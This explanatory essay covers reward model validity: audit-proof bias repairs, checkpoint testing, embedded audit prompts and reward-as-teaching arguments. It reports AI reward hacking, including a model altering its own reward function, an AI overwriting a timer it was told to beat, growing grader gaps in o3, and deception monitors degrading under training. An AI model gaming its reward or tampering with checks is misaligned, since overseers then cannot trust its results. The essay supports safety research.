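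It is also hard to predict which feature will change. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had behaved badly, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty might increase sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change detectably in the training runs.

### Why the repair passes its own audit

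Lamparth and colleagues define a score's reliance on a feature through linear regression. A developer measures several features of each audited response, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and finds the weights with which those features best predict the score. The weight on length is the score's reliance on length. In symbols,

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR̃]

Here Φ is the list of features, R̃ is the score, E is an average over the audited responses, and g is the list of weights.

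Suppose the weights are 0.5 for length, 0.3 for confidence and 1.0 for accuracy, with each feature measured in standard deviations. The standard repair subtracts 0.5 × length from every score. If the developer reruns the regression on the same responses, the weight on length will be exactly zero and the other two will still be 0.3 and 1.0. In the regression formula, E[Φ × length] is one column of the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ], so the subtraction lowers the weight on length by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The repair would therefore pass this audit even if training on the repaired score ruined the policy.

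What the policy does depends on which features go together in the responses it can write. Suppose the features follow bell curves under the starting policy. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy shifts the average of each feature by

(its own weight + each other weight × that feature's correlation with it) / β

Removing the score's weight of *a* on length therefore changes average confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. If the policy's longer answers tend to hedge more, ρ is negative and confidence rises. With a = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and β = 0.5, confidence rises by 0.4 standard deviations, even though the score's weight on confidence hasn't changed.

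Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policy trained on the repaired score with the policy trained on the original one. They check whether true reward changed and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature moves |
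|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They place the length penalty in the bottom right cell. A repair can also move to a different cell when the developer estimates the weights on a different audit set, such as one labelled by a language model instead of people. Overcorrection can mean that the penalty was too large, or that the feature was partly relevant, as length often is. A developer can find out which by trying smaller penalties. If half the penalty raises true reward, the full penalty was too large. If no fraction helps, the feature probably mattered.

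### Four cases that look identical in an audit

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Each case has three features, labelled here as length, confidence and accuracy. In every case the score is the sum of the features, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the repair removes length from the score. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set. The table gives the correlations under each starting policy, with β = 1.

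| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes come from the formula −ρa/β with a = 1. The audited responses, their features, their true rewards, and their scores before and after the repair are the same in all four rows, so any accuracy, win rate or correlation calculated from them is the same too. The auditor can't fix this by learning the true reward of every audited response, because none of those responses shows which features occur together in the policy's own writing.

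The proof assumes that scores and features are bounded, which Lamparth and colleagues ensure by cutting off the far tails of the bell curves. It also assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others, that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real text breaks some of these conditions; for example, a two-word answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks. But the proof only needs four cases to exist, so it shows that an audit can fail completely, but not how often audits fail.

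It also requires the audited responses to come from somewhere other than the starting policy. The housing office's 500 audited answers came from its current assistant, which is where training starts. The office could therefore estimate the result of training by weighting each audited answer in proportion to e^(score/β), as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. This works only for mild optimization. If scores follow a bell curve, 500 reweighted answers are about as informative as 500 × e^(−2 × KL) answers from the trained policy. That is 184 answers at a KL divergence of 0.5, but only 9 at a KL divergence of 2.

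However, a developer can always identify the outcome by also sampling from the policies trained with and without the repair, almost by definition, because the outcomes depend on average true reward and average features under those two policies. The practical difficulty is measuring them, since someone has to judge the true quality of new responses, and a feature missing from the list can change without anyone noticing. Averages can also hide a change that makes some answers much more confident and others much less confident.

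Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with the evidence needed to certify success. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. For 12 others, researchers reported better results from optimized policies but didn't list untargeted features. For the remaining 13, researchers didn't measure the change in quality after optimization. Many of these repairs may still work well, since the survey covers what researchers reported.

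The retests show that a repair can look better in an audit than in use. One published method adjusts scores to remove their overall relationship with length. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of ordinary instructions. That correlation pools all the prompts, but best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models ended with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before the repair. On school mathematics problems, all five favored longer responses after the repair. After best-of-n selection, the win rate on ordinary instructions fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and one model lost 3.6 points of accuracy in mathematics.

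### Sampling from the policy as it trains

Training can make rare faults common, so fresh samples can reveal faults that the original audit missed. In the earlier example of the meaningless reference number, a sample of 500 answers would contain an average of 0.5 flawed answers before training and about 480 after training to the optimum with β = 1.

To test a repair, the office could follow these steps, which build on Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations.

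1. Before training, write down the features to track, the size of the samples and the rule for stopping.
2. Train from the same starting policy with the original score and with the repaired one, and save each policy at KL divergences of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Compare the two runs at equal KL divergence, because subtracting a feature also changes the spread of the scores, which has the same effect as changing β.
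3. At each of these checkpoints, sample answers to questions that training didn't use. Have advisers compare them with the starting assistant's answers without knowing which is which.
4. Measure features that the repair didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
5. Score the same answers with a second reward model that played no part in training, preferably one built from a different language model and different labels.
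6. Repeat a smaller version of the test with a starting policy from another model family, since the same repair can succeed with one and fail with another.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The office has added a length penalty. At each checkpoint, three advisers judge 200 answers, and the office takes the majority choice. Gains are in standard deviations, and an answer counts as overconfident if it states a doubtful point of law as certain.

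| KL divergence | Gain in training score | Gain on second scorer | Advisers prefer the trained policy | Average words | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 180 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 61% | 165 | 11% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 66% | 155 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 64% | 145 | 23% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 55% | 130 | 38% |

The office decided in advance to stop training if the 95 percent interval for the advisers' preference included 50 percent, or if an untargeted fault had become detectably more common than at the start. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the preference is about 7 points, so the first rule would stop training only at a KL divergence of 8. The second rule stops it at 4, because overconfident answers have risen from 10 to 23 percent and the margin on that rise is also about 7 points. The office therefore keeps the policy saved at 2. Only the count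 of overconfident answers gave an early warning, since at 4 both scorers' scores were still rising and the advisers' preference had barely moved.

This doesn't yet show that the repair succeeded, because the office still has to compare the repaired policy with the one trained on the original score. Suppose that at a KL divergence of 2 the advisers prefer the repaired policy's answers to the original's in 59 percent of 200 direct comparisons. The margin of error is again about 7 points, so the repair probably helped. But if 9 percent of the original policy's answers are overconfident and 14 percent of the repaired policy's are, these samples are too small to establish that the difference is real. To tell a success from a contaminated success, the office would need about 630 answers from each policy, which would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

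In this example, the advisers make 3,000 judgements, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Tracking more features takes less work than collecting more judgements, but it produces false alarms. If the office tests for three faults at each of four checkpoints, and each test has a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26 percent, assuming the tests are independent. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer substitutions. That seems reasonable here, because the office can check an alarm by sampling more answers before it abandons a training run.

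A stopping rule limits how far a fault can grow but doesn't remove it. It doesn't help if the harm begins with the first training steps, and a cautious rule stops training while real improvement is still possible, as it did in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

The second scorer needs checking too, even if nobody trained against it. The LessWrong report *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes experiments with a language model that monitors for deception and a probe, which is a simple classifier that looks for deception in another model's internal activations. Training against either one sometimes made the other less accurate. The experiments are preliminary and concern deception, not helpfulness, but they are a reason to compare the second scorer with the advisers at every checkpoint. If the office repeatedly uses the second scorer to choose among checkpoints,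 it is also optimizing for that score to a small degree.

### Audit questions inside the test

Testing researchers faced the same problem with separate audit tests, such as the one Koretz and colleagues gave in 1990. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) note that suitable tests are often unavailable, and that the American national assessment covers only three grades and isn't given every year. They add that audit tests usually have a different scale from the official test and may leave out different pupils. Phelps's objection about effort also applies to audit tests.

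Koretz and Béguin propose putting the audit inside the official test. Score inflation depends on predictable questions, so a self-monitoring assessment includes some that are harder to prepare for, and researchers compare results on those with results on the familiar ones. Content audit items cover material that matters to the conclusion but the test normally leaves out. Style audit items cover the usual material in an unfamiliar form, such as a downward-sloping line when past tests have always shown upward-sloping ones. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that fit how large testing programmes already repeat some questions from year to year.

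A 2004 study by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless used mathematics questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Questions that closely resembled others in both content and style were generally easier than questions that shared only the content. This evidence that style matters supports the reasoning behind style audit items, but it doesn't test whether a self-monitoring assessment measures inflation correctly.

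The housing office could run a similar check during training. One prompt in twenty could be a content audit prompt on a topic that the training questions neglect, such as heating. The reward model would score the answers, but the training algorithm wouldn't use those scores to update the policy. Because reward scores have no common zero across prompts, the office should record each answer's gain in score over the starting assistant's answer to the same prompt.

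For the style audit, the office could have another language model rewrite the starting and trained assistants' answers as plain prose of similar length, then score the rewritten versions. Advisers would check a sample to make sure the advice hadn't changed. Suppose the average gain is 2.0 points on ordinary prompts, 1.3 on the heating prompts and 1.4 on ordinary prompts after rewriting. Then about 0.6 of the 2.0 points came from style. The 0.7-point shortfall on heating is harder to interpret. Some of it may be inflation, but a policy usually improves less on topics it wasn't trained on. How much the shortfall matters depends on whether the office claims that the assistant has improved on housing questions in general or only on the kinds in its training.

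If the reward comes from a rubric, the office can hold back some of the criteria. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher as saying, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." With ten criteria, the office could train on eight and grade the other two only as an audit.

An advantage of embedding the audit over running a separate test is that a reward-seeking policy has no cue for treating the audit prompts differently if they look just like the others. For the same reason, the embedded audit can't show how that policy behaves when nothing suggests grading. Embedding the audit takes little extra computation, but people have to write new audit prompts regularly, because repeated ones would become as predictable as the old test questions if their scores ever influenced training. Since the same reward model scores everything, a convincing false statement can pass both kinds of audit.

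### Automatic detectors

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes the Evaluator Stress Test, which is meant to detect such exploitation automatically. The test's figures for reinforcement learning are 78.4 percent precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 81.7 percent recall (the share of real cases it catches). The paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the same two figures for six detectors working together, so they are better evidence for those detectors than for stress-testing an evaluator.

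The detectors monitored systems learning video games, simulated robot movement and maze navigation, as well as three tasks designed to invite exploitation. One detector raises an alarm when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departs from its usual value. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two, measured over 50 steps, falls more than 0.5 below the value expected from early training. Others look for unusual sequences of actions or implausibly high scores. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and Shihab and colleagues calculated precision and recall from those labels. They chose the alarm thresholds using the same episodes, so the figures may be somewhat too high, even though they used cross-validation.

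The extra computation was under 5 percent, but for a chatbot most of the added work would be labeling. A program can calculate a game's true objective at every step, whereas an adviser has to judge the true quality of housing advice. Detectors that compare proxy and true reward would therefore need the same fresh labels as the checkpoint tests. Detectors that learn what is normal from early training would miss any fault present from the beginning.

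Precision depends on how common exploitation is. If half of the labelled episodes contained it, the two figures would imply false alarms on about 22.5 percent of normal episodes. If only 5 percent of the office's answers exploited the score, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 25 of every 100 answers, and only 4 of those flags would be correct. The detector could still help choose which answers advisers should read first.

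### Ensembles and repeated relabelling

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Averaging reduces errors that the models make independently but not the ones they share. In the earlier example, where a score correlated 0.80 with true value, suppose half of the error variance is common to all the models. Averaging five of them raises the correlation to 0.86, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.88.

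Averaging also protects poorly against rare, enormous errors. If a fake reference number adds 1,000 points to the score from one model in five, it adds 200 to the average. Using the lowest of the five scores would remove that advantage, unless all five models shared the flaw. However, a single model could then lower the final score on its own, so one model's penalty for a dialect would count in full.

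Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concludes in its title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Training and running five models takes roughly five times as much computation as one model of the same size. An ensemble can't catch errors that all its models share, and they may share many if the office trains them on the same labels or builds them from the same language model. In that case, agreement among them is weak evidence that a score is right.

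Repeated relabelling deals more directly with the change in the policy's answers. The office has advisers label answers from the current policy, retrains the reward model on the old and new labels together, and then continues training the policy. The new labels cover the answers the policy now writes, including those with flaws that training has made common. If three advisers each compare 500 pairs, each round requires 1,500 judgements and retraining the reward model.

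The new labels reflect the labellers' weaknesses, and hiring experts doesn't necessarily solve this. In a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated the same mental-health answers with a shared rubric. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was only 0.09 to 0.30. Interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so adding more ratings would not have produced a standard they all accepted.

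Lamparth and colleagues also warn that if developers don't check each round on samples from the trained policy, one round can move a bias to a new feature that the next has to repair. After adding the length penalty, for example, the office might penalize confident wording and get answers that hedge everything. It should therefore keep measuring the features it has already repaired, and keep some answers from every earlier policy in the test set, to detect when an old fault returns.

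## Whether a training signal has to be a measurement

The checks described so far would require thousands of adviser judgements from the housing office, and they all assume that a reward score should accurately describe the answer it scores. A developer could reject that assumption, because what the score means may not matter if training on it produces an assistant that helps tenants.

### Scores as claims

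Jacobs and Wallach, with 18 colleagues, extended their argument about fairness to generative AI in *Position* (2025). They argue that evaluations of AI systems make claims about abstract and disputed concepts, and that social scientists have long experience in supporting such claims. To measure how much a system's output demeans social groups, for example, someone would first write a definition that connects the concept to something observable, such as a list of linguistic patterns that includes comparing a group to an animal. They would then build the instrument, for instance by writing guidelines for annotators. Keeping these steps separate lets people who aren't engineers challenge the definition, perhaps by pointing out that the list omits slurs.

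A developer who calls a number a harmlessness score, or tells a customer that an assistant is safer because the number rose, is making a claim that needs support. Even a developer who never publishes a score interprets it when using it to decide which of two training runs to keep.

A score needs more evidence of validity when it is used as a reward than when it is used for evaluation. Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to specify which outputs they want to draw conclusions about, and to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Unlike evaluation, training changes the system's outputs with every update, so the developer has to keep renewing the evidence. The size of the gaps between scores also matters, as it did for the goldfish poems.

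### Scores as teaching

On the teaching view, a reward is good if training on it yields a good policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best support for this view. It proves that a policy can improve very slowly even when the reward model used to train it ranks every pair of answers correctly.

The cause is low reward variance, meaning that the answers a policy tends to write all get nearly the same score. Suppose the office's assistant writes a poor, a fair and a good answer equally often, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to a tenant. Reward model A scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and its other scores go to answers the assistant almost never writes. Reward model B scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, so it ranks the poor answer above the fair one. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer.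 For that policy, B still raises the true value of the assistant's answers 25 times as fast as A at first, because B scores the good answer well above the other two.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

minimum time ∝ 1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is computed under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum training time tenfold, other things being equal. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the score used in training. When scores barely differ, the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly from there, so training stays slow for a while.

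Two further results have been proved for the simplified policy with one weight per answer. First, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that is almost entirely wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, the fast one might order only 0.2 percent of pairs correctly, but it works because it scores one good answer far above everything else. Second, which of two reward models is better for training can depend on the starting policy.

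Razin and colleagues used a public reward model as a stand-in for the true reward in their experiments. They trained five reward models for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, varying the share of training comparisons that were between that model's own answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward, all normalized to the same scale.

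| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

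Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

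With six data points, the 95 percent interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers also rank the five trained reward models in the same order, so those five can't show which property matters. The squeezed reward, which the researchers built to separate the two properties, and the true reward provide the evidence that does. This shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee fast learning, but it gives little indication of how often low variance is the main problem in practice.

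Training speed isn't the only thing that matters, either. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score produced the highest variance for every starting policy and the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but that rise didn't carry over to the true reward. In best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't learn, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

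Doubling all the scores quadruples their variance, but it also magnifies the noise in the gradient estimate, which training computes from a limited number of sampled answers. In preliminary experiments, scaling up the scores didn't change the trends.

The true reward was perfectly valid by construction, yet for a time it trained the policy less well than an imperfect copy did, which is a difficulty for the measurement view. The teaching view still requires measurement, because someone has to decide whether the trained policy is good. Razin and colleagues used a reward model for this, and Frick and colleagues used public votes. The teaching view may make measurement easier, though, because advisers can judge a few hundred answers from a finished assistant with less effort than it would take to vouch for every score used to train it.

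### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a reward changes how a network behaves and doesn't represent how good something is. Turner describes a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The button press changes the robot's network so that it recognizes and picks up trash more readily in similar situations. On this account, the network doesn't learn from a reward of 1 that a tidy room is worth 1. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and thinking about which behavior each reward will strengthen.

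Turner also argues that training generally won't produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake. Such a system would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

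Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner also withdrew one argument because language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner still holds that in most observed reward hacking the model isn't pursuing reward itself but doing something like writing the expected answers to a unit test into the program. The post cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader objected that an AI system told to minimize a program's running time had overwritten the timer, and doubted that the distinction is natural.

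Højmark and colleagues' later results for o3, in which the grader gap tended to grow during training, are closer to reward-seeking than one would expect from the 2022 essay. But they don't test whether a policy would give up a finished task to get a reward.

Even if Turner is right, the office still has to find out which features of a response go along with reward. Bullet points could be one such feature. If they tend to come with high scores, training will strengthen them. A good way to check is to edit texts and see whether adding bullet points raises the score. These tests are still necessary, but Turner's essay gives a different reason for running them.

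It does give the office more freedom in designing rewards. At first, the office might give full reward to any answer with the correct deadline, and reward completeness only once the assistant gets deadlines right. The early scores would measure helpfulness poorly but might be a sensible way to train the assistant. Such a reward is risky if anyone later takes it as a statement of what tenants need. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. An adviser may prefer answers that say "keep a copy", for example, only because a copy could help in a later dispute.

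### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers who study reward models and those who study evaluation metrics are working on the same task without learning much from each other. Both a reward model and an evaluation metric, such as a program that scores translations, take a generated text and return a number for its quality. A metric usually covers one task and a reward model many, but both can pick up spurious features and need good human judgements and clear definitions.

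To measure the separation, Gehrmann searched for up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and used keywords to classify the works they cited. Citations between the fields made up less than 10 percent of the total. Nearly 40 percent of the citations in papers on reward models were to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning. Gehrmann cautions that the exact figures depend on the keywords.

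He then tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. The figures below are for the hard pairs.

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
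| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi is the best of the three only for translations into Chinese and does badly on translations into English. That is still a strong result for such a small, old model. The benchmark originally included no translation metric for comparison.

Gehrmann made the reverse comparison by asking several language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarized, then comparing their answers with human judgements. A metric trained on data of the same kind did better than all of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human raters, so the two models may rely on similar features of the text.

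Both experiments used general language models as judges, not reward models trained on preferences. They also tested how well each system scores existing texts, not how well a policy learns from its scores. The results support Gehrmann's advice to try existing metrics before building something new, but they don't show that a good metric makes a good reward. Gehrmann says that metrics and rewards can't replace each other, because a score that developers optimize stops being a good check on the result. He wants the fields to share methods without merging, partly so that a few benchmarks don't determine what every developer optimizes.

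### Where the comparison with test-takers is weakest

A score can measure the quality of a single answer in the ordinary sense, as a reading test measures how well a child reads. The child can read to some extent before taking the test, while a trained assistant's answer may exist only because similar answers scored well. But if the answer says the tenant has 14 days to reply, it is right or wrong about this however the assistant came to write it. The comparison fails for the whole set of answers, because a test designer can describe the children before writing the test, while the office can't describe the trained assistant's answers before training.

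Training also searches for the instrument's errors on a scale no pupil can match, but it doesn't always find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to exploit them, built to study how reward hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry an exploit over from one problem to others. When they fine-tuned models on examples, the GPT-OSS models carried exploits over much more readily. How much an error matters may therefore depend on the policy as well as the reward model.

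Accounts of validity also differ on whether an exploited error counts against the instrument. Under Borsboom and colleagues' causal account, it does when a meaningless reference number in an answer causes a high score. A test designer could reply that such an answer lies outside the population the test was meant for, much as reading high when somebody leans on it doesn't make a bathroom scale faulty.

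That reply works only if someone can keep such cases out. Schools have invigilators to do this, and an office that uses the score only to choose among its current assistant's answers can limit its claim about the score to those answers. If the office trains on the score, its claim must cover the policy's future answers, including any with fake reference numbers.

### Which disagreements matter in practice

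Some of these disputes are about words. Once the office has decided to train on the score, it has to find and fix the reference-number error whether it calls the reward model invalid or misapplied. It also doesn't matter whether people call a reward model a metric, as long as the office tries the available metrics and separately checks the trained assistant. The office could also stop calling its score a measurement if it bases no claims on the score and judges the finished assistant by other means.

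Other disputes would change what the office does, and experiments could settle them.

| Question | What the office would do if the answer is yes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do reward models that pass editing tests train better assistants than ones with the same accuracy and variance that fail? | Pay for the tests before training | Train several assistants with each kind and have advisers compare them blind |
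| Can a reward that deliberately misranks answers train a better assistant than an accurate one? | Design rewards as lesson plans | Compare the two over training runs long enough for an early lead to disappear |
| Do specialized metrics make better rewards than general reward models? | Use a metric for each task that has one | Train on both and have experts judge the resulting policies |
| Does ordinary training produce policies that choose reward over a finished task? | Spend more on checking behavior that nobody appears to be grading | Offer trained policies that choice in many different settings |

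If a training signal does not have to be a measurement, that would be a serious problem for the measurement view as advice about training, but claims based on the scores would still need support.

### When a program checks the answer

A program can sometimes replace the reward model. Suppose the office gives its assistant the date of a landlord's letter and asks for the last day to reply. A program calculates the correct date and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the program is correct, the score clearly shows whether the assistant gave the right date.

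Validity then depends on the choice of tasks. To say that the assistant handles deadlines well, or even that it gives good advice, the office has to show that its tasks cover the cases tenants bring, such as letters that arrive late or deadlines that fall on a public holiday. The claim that training on dates also improves advice about damp needs separate evidence. Gehrmann notes that training on checkable problems has led to broader improvements, but doesn't think this makes reward models obsolete for tasks that no program can check.

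Wang and colleagues note that such rewards also usually ignore the steps behind the final answer. Suppose the office uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and the assistant can work out 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest. It will get 70 percent right, and one in seven of its rewarded answers will be a lucky guess. Training will strengthen whatever reasoning came before those guesses. Asking for an exact date instead would make lucky guesses rarer, so the form of the task matters as well as its topic.

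Razin and colleagues' theorem applies here too. If the assistant solves a task with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred tries, and zero when it always or never succeeds. Tasks the assistant sometimes gets right are therefore best for teaching it, but measurement works best with tasks that represent what tenants ask.

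Suppose the office has 200 deadline tasks representative of tenants' questions. The assistant always solves 120 of them, never solves 40, and solves the other 40 half the time, for an overall success rate of 70 percent. At first, it can learn only from the last 40, so the office trains it on those, and its success rate on them rises from 50 to 90 percent. If nothing else changes, its rate on all 200 rises from 70 to 78 percent. Even though the program scored every answer correctly, the office would overstate the assistant's progress on deadlines fivefold if it reported the 40-point gain. The office needs one set of tasks for training and another, sampled from tenants' real questions, for reporting results.
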